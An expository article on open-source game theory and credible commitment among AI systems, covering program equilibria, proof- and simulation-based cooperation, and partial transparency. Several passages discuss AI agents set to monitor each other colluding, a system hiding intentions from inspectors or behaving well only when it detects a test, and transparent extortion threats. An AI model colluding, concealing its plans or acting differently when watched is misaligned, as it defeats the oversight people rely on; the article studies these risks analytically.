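# Mutually transparent AI architectures and credible commitment

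## The commitment problem and the idea of AI systems that read each other

Mutually transparent AI architectures are designs that would let AI systems inspect each other's decision-making before they interact, in order to make their promises believable. Two parties who would both gain from an agreement often fail to reach it because neither can be sure the other will keep it. An AI system that could inspect how its partner makes decisions might have better grounds for trust than the partner's word. The idea draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on early writing about AI safety, some of it older than the kind of AI now in use.

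The standard model of the commitment problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
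| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A therefore expects to get exactly 1 more by defecting, however likely A thinks B is to cooperate. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 0, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

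Suppose now that the players can talk first, and B promises to cooperate. B loses nothing by promising, and A's cooperation is worth 3 points to B whether or not B keeps its word. B would therefore make the promise either way, so A learns nothing from it. Even if A believed B, A would still do better by defecting, scoring 3 instead of 2. A conditional promise, that B will cooperate if A does and defect if A defects, would change A's incentives. If A believes it, A expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. But something has to hold B to the promise, because once A has cooperated, B can get 3 by defecting.

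### How promises become credible

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out, even when breaking it would benefit the maker. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the classic treatment of the idea, argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, saying "not a dollar more" achieves little. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he need only tell the seller the truth. This works only if the seller can see the bet and nobody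 can undo it. Schelling notes that the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer.

Threats and firm offers bind a party against its opponent, while a promise binds it in the opponent's favour. Schelling thought a promise necessary wherever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. He describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear silence, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. One of the small games at the end of his essay has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He notes that only the second player needs to be able to bind itself if the players move in turn, but both need to if they move at the same time.

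People make commitments credible mostly by changing the payoffs. A contract lets the injured party sue. In the game above, cheating gains a player 1 point, so any penalty that reliably takes away more than 1 point makes cooperation the better choice. Schelling observes that the "right" to be sued is a privilege of corporations, because without it they could hardly borrow. Reputation and the threat of retaliation can work without a court. If two players may meet again, and each will stop cooperating for good after one betrayal, then cheating wins 3 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperation brings 2 every time. With these numbers, cheating brings no advantage if the chance of a further round, after each one, is at least one in three. But these methods require an enforcer or the prospect of meeting again, and someone able to see what happened. A contractor with no assets cannot pay damages,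 a bargainer with no audience has no reputation to put at risk, and a man who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove that he delivered it.

Dealings between advanced AI systems might lack the same supports. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) considers a world with several powerful AI systems, none of them dominant, and no law strong enough to bind them all. The post compares this to international relations, where, on standard theories, states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid because neither can commit to peace terms. Repeated interaction may help less among AI systems than among people. If the stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later, and an agent that might wipe out its rivals expects few later dealings with them. A commenter replied that the problem with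 low-stakes honesty partly corrects itself, because if such honesty proves little, fewer deceivers will bother with it, and it becomes better evidence again.

### The proposal

Inspection could make commitments credible without a court or long acquaintance. Software can be inspected in a way that minds cannot. An ordinary program's source code is the text of the instructions its programmers wrote, and another program can take that text as input. A neural network has an architecture, the layout of layers and connections through which numbers pass, and weights, the numbers that set the strength of those connections. A large network has billions of weights, which training sets through repeated small adjustments. Both kinds of system are stored as files that their owners can copy and share. Duclaux and colleagues use "mutual transparency" to describe any case in which two commitment devices have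 access to each other's internal workings, and they count company bylaws and constitutions as commitment devices alongside code and weights.

In a simultaneous game, B must choose before seeing A's act, but inspection lets B base its choice on A's decision procedure, whatever in A turns information into action, because that exists beforehand. Suppose B runs the rule "cooperate with a procedure that will cooperate with me, otherwise defect", and A can read that rule. If A switches to a procedure that defects, B will defect too, and A loses the cooperation it hoped to exploit. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this in 2004 with a model in which players submit programs that can read each other's code and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

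Early discussion of AI safety gave people a reason to think real systems might come to resemble such programs. Leskelä recalls that writers often assumed advanced AI would rest on an understanding of the basic principles of intelligence. Such an AI could have a compact, principled design made of parts with known functions, and any similarly intelligent system could predict its behavior from its structure. "Checking each other's source code" was shorthand for making such predictions.

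Leskelä uses the term "commitment ability" for an agent's ability to get others to model its relevant actions and future behaviour in a way that matches its model of itself, or its real intentions. Leskelä notes that this is wider than Schelling's notion. It is also weaker in one respect, because it doesn't require the agent to bind itself, as Schelling's buyer does. The agent only has to make others understand it correctly, and they may correctly understand that it plans to defect. For transparency to produce cooperation, the agent must also have adopted, before others inspect it, a procedure that gives them reason to cooperate.

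A bolder version of the proposal merges the two parties. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, compared two AI systems to two corporations that can either trade or merge. Trade brings ongoing costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts. Instead, the two systems could build a third, give it all their information and assets, and have it maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes. In the game above, a merged agent that weighted A and B equally would compare totals of 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 if one side defects and 0 if both do, so it would cooperate on both sides. Each parent need only check the new system while it is being built. Dai, one of the idea's proponents, thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and so saw as early as 2008 that inspecting a system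 already in operation might be the hard part.

Dai qualified the argument within two months in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), which reported cases in which two systems that are rational by the standards of decision theory would not agree to merge into a third rational system, though they might agree on an irrational one. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he still held that AI systems would probably coordinate far more easily than people do, for example by merging. He concluded that such systems would not need human law to keep the peace among themselves. He also concluded that a system whose makers had kept the power to shut it down or alter it apparently could not merge with one whose makers had not, which would put the safer design at a competitive disadvantage.

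Making commitments more credible can harm others. Clifton's (2020) research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. A driver has less reason to throw it out if the other cannot see it happen, so transparency can encourage reckless commitments as well as peaceful ones. Leskelä suspects that transparency would help promises more than threats, because the other side has to work to verify one's intentions, and the target of a threat has little reason to do so. Duclaux and colleagues worry that when developers set AI agents to check one another, agents that can trust each other may cover for each other. In that setting, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a model of collusion.

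### Why trained networks put the proposal in doubt

The expectation that AI designs would be compact has not been borne out so far. When Leskelä wrote, progress was coming much more from training ever larger systems than from better understanding how thinking works. The main training method was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The leading systems of 2026 are still large trained networks.

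The source code that runs a neural network is short and fairly standard. It multiplies numbers by weights and passes the results to the next layer. A reader could check every line and know almost nothing about whether the system keeps its agreements, because that depends on the weights, which nobody wrote with a meaning in mind. Leskelä compares the reader's position to that of a neuroscientist. No human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict the animal's next movement. Even the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists have mapped, is still mostly not understood after years of attempts to emulate it. A far more intelligent reader might do no better with a network about as complex as itself.

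Another commenter objected to the comparison because biologists have the worm's wiring diagram but may lack the strengths of its connections, which they would need to simulate its nervous system. An AI system reading an artificial network can have every weight, so it can copy the network, place the copy in a made-up situation where betrayal would benefit it, and watch what it does. Much of the modern case for mutual transparency relies on how easy it is to test an opaque network this way, even though the network is hard to read. However, the copy may behave well only because it can detect that the situation is made up.

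Leskelä thinks AI systems could be even worse than people at getting others to believe them. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living with one another, while two networks trained by different methods on different tasks may have little in common to help them understand each other. The post also suggests that systems more capable than human researchers might discover cleaner designs and rebuild themselves to be readable, if that brought them enough trade. Early systems would then be poor at commitment and their successors good at it. This is speculative, and Leskelä points out that a system could arrange something in its surroundings before rebuilding itself, so that inspecting its new internals would reveal nothing. The parties could instead use networks designed from the start to be readable, or jointly build a much more powerful arbiter, but both options have drawbacks.

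### What the evidence has to answer

Whether mutual transparency can support commitment comes down to four questions, and a system may pass on one and fail on another.

A reader can usually follow the procedure in a ten-line program. For a network with billions of weights, that depends on what tools can extract, and on whether that includes how the system will act when it would gain by cheating, which is what the reader cares about.

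A system that nobody can read may still be described, by itself or by an analyst, but the description may be inaccurate. Leskelä's definition requires only that others' model of the agent match the agent's own, and according to the post, an agent's model of itself can be wrong. A sincere system could therefore meet the definition and still mislead its partner.

The source code a machine discloses does not prove that the machine will follow it. The agenda's chapter on credibility, which the Effective Altruism Foundation also published as a post, describes two robots that exchange source code and then each press a button to cooperate or defect. The code may output "cooperate" while the robot presses the button to defect.

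A system might hide its intentions even when others can inspect it. It could keep its plans out of the parts they inspect, or describe itself truthfully but omit a process it started earlier. Leskelä considers it a fundamental unknown how hard it is to hide intentions well compared with detecting the attempt. The balance probably depends on the relative skill of the two sides.

Theorems, experiments and observations of deployed software provide evidence about different parts of the commitment problem. A theorem establishes what follows from its assumptions, typically that each program sees the other's true code and that this code is what runs, but not whether any real system meets them. An experiment on real models can measure how well a method of reading them works, or how often a model's self-description is accurate, for those models under those conditions. It shows less when the subject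 can recognise a test, since, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a player whom others know only through test inputs can behave differently on every other input without anyone noticing. Observation of deployed software shows what happens when real money is at stake, but the effects of transparency are hard to separate from those of law, reputation and repeated business, and a successful deception may never be recorded.

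## Theorems about programs that read each other's source code

A conditional promise is hard to make believable in words but easy to write as a program. In a program game, players submit programs to play an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, for them. Each program receives the other program's text as input and outputs an action. The two actions determine the players' payoffs, as in the ordinary game, and the players do nothing after submitting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing only their own program.

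The notation run(p, q) means the action that program p outputs when it receives the text of program q. If A submits p and B submits q, A's action is run(p, q) and B's action is run(q, p). In the ordinary game, A can change only A's own action, so defecting always gains a point. In the program game, replacing p also changes the input to q, so it may change B's action.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

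The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's source code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz used it in 2004, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it back to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s. The program needs a copy of its own source code to make the comparison, and programmers have long known how to write programs that can produce one.

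Suppose A and B both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the mismatch and defects. A then gets 0 if its new program defects or −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same holds for B, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no court or reputation enforces cooperation.

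If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, a trivial edit to one copy ends the cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of one player adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The two programs would still behave identically towards any third program, but their texts differ, so they defect against each other and both players get 0. A C++ program and its faithful Python translation would fail in the same way. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but that helps only with partners the programmer has anticipated.

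### The folk theorems

Text comparison is fragile, but it is enough to prove a very general result. In game theory, a "folk theorem" shows that nearly any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) restates Tennenholtz's version, which says that a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that some choice of strategies produces the payoffs, with each player randomising independently. Individually rational means that each player gets at least its minimax value, which is the payoff from its best response when the others choose their strategies to minimise that payoff. The theorem restricts which programs the players may submit, to avoid programs that never finish running.

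In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best response then earns 0. Any feasible pair of payoffs in which neither player gets less than 0 is therefore an equilibrium outcome. Mutual cooperation is one such outcome. Another is for A to always cooperate while B cooperates half the time, which gives A 0.5 on average and B 2.5. To support it, each player submits a program that plays its part if the other program's text is the prescribed one and defects otherwise. A would prefer the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation, but if A alone changes its program, B's program defects and A gets at most 0.

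Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a similar theorem, that conditional commitments in two-player games can support every feasible payoff pair that gives both players at least their minimax values. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the assumptions of the two theorems. Tennenholtz's programs may randomise while they run, whereas Kalai et al. use deterministic devices and let the players randomise over which device to submit. Their players can also choose whether to make their devices readable. Kalai et al. had human institutions in mind, such as firms competing on price or parties to a legal contract, while Tennenholtz was thinking of software trading over the internet.

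### Cooperation by proof

A program would be less brittle if it judged the other program by its behaviour instead of its wording. Barasz and colleagues study such a program, which they call FairBot. Later papers mostly call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The program reads its opponent's source code and searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

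No program can exploit DUPOC if DUPOC's proof system is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true. DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate, so the opponent does cooperate, and DUPOC never earns −1. A program playing against DUPOC either provably cooperates and earns 2, or DUPOC defects and the program earns at most 0.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if their proof searches can run long enough. Most people expect them to defect, because each copy cooperates only once it proves that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Both searches therefore seem bound to run out, which would make both programs defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try the question without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first. In later talks to about 100 computer science graduate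 students and faculty, Critch and colleagues found that around 95% predicted defection, even after five minutes of discussion.

In fact both copies cooperate. The proof, which Barasz and colleagues credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □X means "there is a proof of X". Löb's theorem is that if a proof system can prove □X → X ("if X is provable, then X is true"), then it can prove X itself.

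By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true" could already prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers. For most statements X, then, the premise □X → X (if X is provable, X is true) is unavailable. But DUPOC's own code supplies this premise for mutual cooperation, because a proof that both copies cooperate causes both to cooperate.

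Barasz and colleagues work through this for two versions of the program that different people might have written. Let P be "the first program cooperates" and Q be "the second program cooperates". The second program's code guarantees □P → Q, and the first program's code guarantees □Q → P. Any proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each half, so "P and Q" is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, "P and Q" is then provable. The argument doesn't depend on the wording of either program, so it still holds if comments are added or a program is translated into another language.

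The circle disappears because a proof can refer to itself. Applied to this case, the standard argument for Löb's theorem runs as follows.

1. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove what S asserts, and by checking the proof of S it can also prove that S is provable. Putting these together, it can prove that both programs cooperate.
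3. A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate.
4. Step 3 is exactly what S asserts, and the steps so far prove it. S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

This works only for self-fulfilling predictions. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a contrary program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. If the program plays a copy of itself, both would find any such proof and defect, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof, so the search fails and both copies cooperate, although their proof system cannot prove that they will.

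Barasz and colleagues worked with idealised agents that can search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop. Critch therefore limited DUPOC to proofs of at most k characters, and proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Suppose a system can prove, for every k, that a statement p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, roughly because writing down k already takes a number of characters proportional to its logarithm. So two copies of DUPOC with a large enough k each find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The result covers any two programs that each cooperate if there is a short enough proof that the other does.

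The theorem gives no figure for the threshold, and small limits on proof length change the outcome. Critch and colleagues note that even the proof that a constant defector defects will not fit into 10 characters, though it should easily fit into a billion, or about 200,000 pages. Finding a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the proof's length. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and two programs that both tried the known proof first would finish almost at once. Building a DUPOC that reaches cooperation on an ordinary computer was then still an open problem, according to Critch and colleagues, as was finding how far two such programs could differ before cooperation failed.

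The result also doesn't require certainty about the opponent's action. Critch and colleagues describe a version of the program that searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q = 0.95.

DUPOC has two weaknesses. It cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may rule out large neural networks, because it may be impossible to prove anything about their outputs. DUPOC also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wrote PrudentBot to correct this second weakness. PrudentBot cooperates only if it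 can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. This extra proof has to show that the opponent's search for a proof fails, so PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system, which adds the assumption that ordinary arithmetic contains no contradiction.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program may be able to run its opponent even when it cannot prove things about it. The obvious method is for the program to run the opponent on the program's own source code and copy the opponent's action. Two programs that both use this method never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

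In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids endless simulation when it plays against a copy of itself. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) defines it, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain stops with probability 1. The last run cooperates and every program further up copies that action, so both players cooperate.

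If ε = 0.05, a chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 runs, counting the first program, although about 5% of chains exceed 58. A constant defector meets cooperation 5% of the time and defection otherwise, so its average payoff is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, compared with 2 if it cooperated.

Mixed strategies do no better. In this game a player gets 3 whenever the opponent cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself. A program that cooperates with probability q meets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so its average payoff is

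3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

This rises with q as long as ε is below 2/3, the bound in Oesterheld's theorem. (His payoffs are each one point higher, which does not affect the bound.) With a larger ε, the program cooperates unconditionally so often that opponents do better by defecting. A smaller ε takes more computing time, since ε = 0.01 would mean 100 runs on average. Unlike DUPOC, the simulating program also takes a small loss against uncooperative opponents, averaging −0.05 against a constant defector.

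Cooper and colleagues interpret the chain of simulations as a repeated game inside the programs, in which each run responds to the previous move. This helps explain why the method has trouble with more than two players. A program with two opponents would have to run both, so each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this growth but may lose information. In one of their three-player examples, player 1 can punish either of the others for defecting. If player 1 simulates player 2 and observes defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

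They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it makes an opening move. Otherwise it simulates every player on the same list with some of the first numbers removed, so that each simulated program calculates that it is in an earlier round. The simulations can therefore nest no deeper than the original count. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax value, which are nearly all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

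Cooper and colleagues prove that without the shared list, simulation-based programs cannot reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem. We still don't know exactly which ones they can reach. The researchers do prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. For small ε, the many-player programs finish with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite because the rare long runs involve exponentially many simulations.

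Oesterheld's note shows that programs using the two robust methods cooperate with each other. When DUPOC meets the simulating program, a proof that the simulator cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate. The simulator either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC, so it would cooperate too. The proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem applies again. Oesterheld extends the result to a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a small chance of cooperation with a constant defector, and to a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld mostly sets aside the limit on proof length, so the theorem describes idealised versions of the proof-based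 programs.

### Outcomes that experts predicted wrongly

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the reverse of DUPOC. It defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CUPOD with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD never exploits anyone and so looks friendlier than DUPOC. A proof that both copies will defect would make them defect, so their defection follows from the same theorem they use to show that two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

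They argue that human institutions that expect to become transparent should first adopt DUPOC-like policies, under which an institution cooperates on evidence that its partner is ready to. Such an institution may start cooperating once the two can inspect each other, whereas one that cooperates because it has no firm evidence against its partner may stop. They also draft an "affidavit" for two institutions with DUPOC-like policies, in which each records that it has inspected the other and both conclude, by circular reasoning, that they will cooperate. The document enforces nothing and only triggers policies that already exist. It is a conjecture that real organisations reason in a way that makes this circular argument valid.

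In the same paper, Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The natural argument is that mirror-image programs should do opposite things, and DUPOC cannot cooperate while its opponent defects. But they saw a gap in this argument, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not swap them inside the proof system it uses, where proofs about one action might be shorter than proofs about the other.

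Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions identically. It adds two symbols to ordinary arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Searches for proofs of mirror-image statements therefore either both succeed or both fail, so mirror-image programs do take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever limit the two programs share. With the payoffs above, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets −1.

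The result applies to that proof system, and a system that handled the two actions differently might lead to a different one. The proof itself is very unlikely to contain an error, because Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of an argument. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. A human reader still has to judge whether ten basic definitions capture the intended concepts.

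The formalisation also exposed a mistake in Critch and colleagues' analysis of a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. In an example they marked as easy, they said that this program and an unconditional cooperator would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, the program defects against everyone. It searches for a proof of a statement that amounts to "either I defect or you do". A proof that it will defect would establish that statement and so make it defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects whatever the opponent does.

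The outcomes of some simple matches are still unknown. For example, one program searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove this, which requires a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues examined the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the outcomes of 9 depend on the same problem. For the same reason, they do not know whether a version of PrudentBot that they built with one length limit for both of its searches cooperates with its own copy. So even when two agents are perfectly transparent and only a few lines long, experts may be unable to say whether they will cooperate.

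### Assumptions behind the theorems

In every theorem so far, each program has the other's exact text. The equilibrium argument depends on this only when A switches to a program that defects and B's program has to respond. If A could switch without changing what B's program reads, B would go on cooperating and A would gain. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with less than perfect information, and in their simulations full cooperation appears only above a threshold of transparency.

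The theorems also define a player's action as the output of the program it submitted, so they exclude the case where a robot presses a button other than the one its disclosed code outputs.

Critch and colleagues give two reasons to think the results extend beyond short programs. One is that the proof of the bounded theorem relies on abilities they regard as features of general intelligence: representing numbers and computations, deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and referring to those derivations and the resources they require. A capable agent that does not use formal logic might therefore behave similarly. This possibility is worth investigating, but nobody has proved a corresponding theorem for trained networks, and DUPOC's safety depends on soundness, which a network's informal reasoning does not guarantee.

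Their other reason is that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of transparency. Players who meet once can settle into a Nash equilibrium only if each has accurate beliefs about what the other will do, and those beliefs must come from somewhere. Critch and colleagues argue that the same source could often reveal conditional commitments too. But a conditional commitment deters a player from cheating only if the player knows how its partner would have responded to a different choice, which is more than it needs to know to predict what the partner will do in the situation at hand.

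Even when all the assumptions hold, cooperation is only one of many equilibria. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only their own program. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a library of eight programs, allowing players to randomise over which program to submit. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both players cooperate and get 2, and in the second, both defect and get 0. The third is a single mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times in 18, for an average payoff of 1.5.

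They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Starting from random mixtures of the eight programs, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did. DUPOC seems to sustain this cooperation, since both players submit it with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program library. The simulations suggest that cooperation is the more likely result when successful strategies spread. They are weaker evidence about two agents that meet once and must choose programs without a population's history to guide them.

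Such agents could also disagree about which cooperative equilibrium to seek. If A submits the text that supports an even split and B submits the text for the arrangement that gives B 2.5, the texts don't match and both agents get 0. Proof and simulation help with differences in wording, but not with disagreement about terms.

### Transparency in the service of threats

B's side of that lopsided arrangement works as a threat. B's program cooperates half the time if A always cooperates, and defects if A does anything else. If A learns this before choosing and cannot change it, A's best reply is to accept 0.5. B could also demand more. If B cooperates with probability p and A always cooperates, A gets 3p − 1 and B gets 3 − p. A still does better by accepting than by refusing at any p above one third, and B's payoff approaches 2.67 as p falls toward that limit. Extortion is credible here for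 the same reason a conditional promise is, because the other side can read the commitment and its maker can no longer change it. If both players commit to such demands, both end up with 0.

Leskelä's suspicion that transparency favours promises depends on the target of a threat being able to decline to look at the other's code. Program games leave out this choice, because each program automatically receives the other's text. The target is usually better off unconvinced, since a threat it doesn't believe cannot change its behaviour, and carrying the threat out may bring the threatener only losses.

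Simple automatic devices are an exception because they take so little effort to verify. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes commitments that an agent places in an external mechanism, which responds predictably to its surroundings and which any outsider can understand. Leskelä's example is the nuclear control system that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War, which sensor readings alone could trigger. The target only has to learn that such a device exists and what triggers it, not study its builder's intentions. The device is therefore hard to ignore, and refusing to inspect its builder offers no protection. Refusing to look has a drawback even with complex agents, because a party that won't read another's decision procedure for fear of finding a threat can't verify the other's promises either.

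## Theory of partial, noisy and costly transparency

Programs that read each other's exact code can sustain cooperation because neither can change what it does without changing the code the other reads. Real AI systems will rarely see that much of each other. A company may let outsiders query its model without giving them the weights, an inspection may be inaccurate, and a thorough inspection may cost more than the deal is worth. Each of these makes what a partner sees a less reliable guide to what the system does.

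### Changes the other side cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a belief about the other player's program instead of the other player's code. A's belief assigns a probability to each program B might have submitted. A "transparency map" determines which belief each of B's possible programs produces. If the belief is always certain and correct, the model reduces to Tennenholtz's program game. If every program produces the same belief, A's program receives no information about B's, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game.

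Between these extremes, what matters most is whether a player can change its behaviour without the other player detecting it. Player A has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief about B that the program might receive, and any action A might want, A could submit another program that takes that action on receiving that belief and produces exactly the same belief in B's program as the original did. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game (those in which nobody randomises over programs) have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

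To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and B's program takes action b. A can switch to a program that looks the same to B but makes a best reply to b. B's program receives the same input as before, so it still takes action b. Because the original pair was an equilibrium, A cannot gain by switching, so A's original action must already have been a best reply to b. The same argument applies to B, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game can be reached by an equilibrium pair of programs that ignore their input and always take those actions.

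In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is impossible in a pure equilibrium if even one player can deviate undetected. Call that player A. The argument above shows that A defects in any pure equilibrium. B would then get −1 by cooperating, and it can always submit a program that defects, so B defects too. An opaque system therefore can't make up for its opacity by reading its partner well.

If B knows A's program only through its answers to test inputs, A can deviate on every other input without B detecting it. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter opportunism only if a program cannot distinguish test inputs from real ones. They connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise when they are being tested.

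The theorem allows the reader to see only part of the system, but that part must constrain what the system does. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle in economics that an extra signal about a worker improves an employment contract only if it gives information about the worker's actions that the results don't. By the same logic, B could read 99% of A's code and learn nothing useful if the remaining 1% can override the rest. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) studies a related problem in protecting targets against attack. The usual models assume that an attacker can watch the defender long enough to learn its strategy, but Conitzer considers an attacker who can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions.

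### How much transparency is enough

To study less extreme cases, Duclaux and colleagues reused their library of eight programs. They gave each program a belief about its opponent that spread probability over all eight, with more on those most similar to the actual opponent. They measured similarity behaviourally, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and syntactically, by counting the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to its size.

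The transparency level t is the average share of a program's initial uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely opponents, that uncertainty is 3 bits, so a level of 0.48 removes about 1.4 bits. Each program also has a caution threshold, and it cooperates if it assigns at least that probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it were sure of the opponent's identity. Under this rule, even DUPOC, the program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, can be exploited. Its proofs are still correct for the programs it counts as cooperative, but its actual opponent may not be one of them.

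At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
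| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

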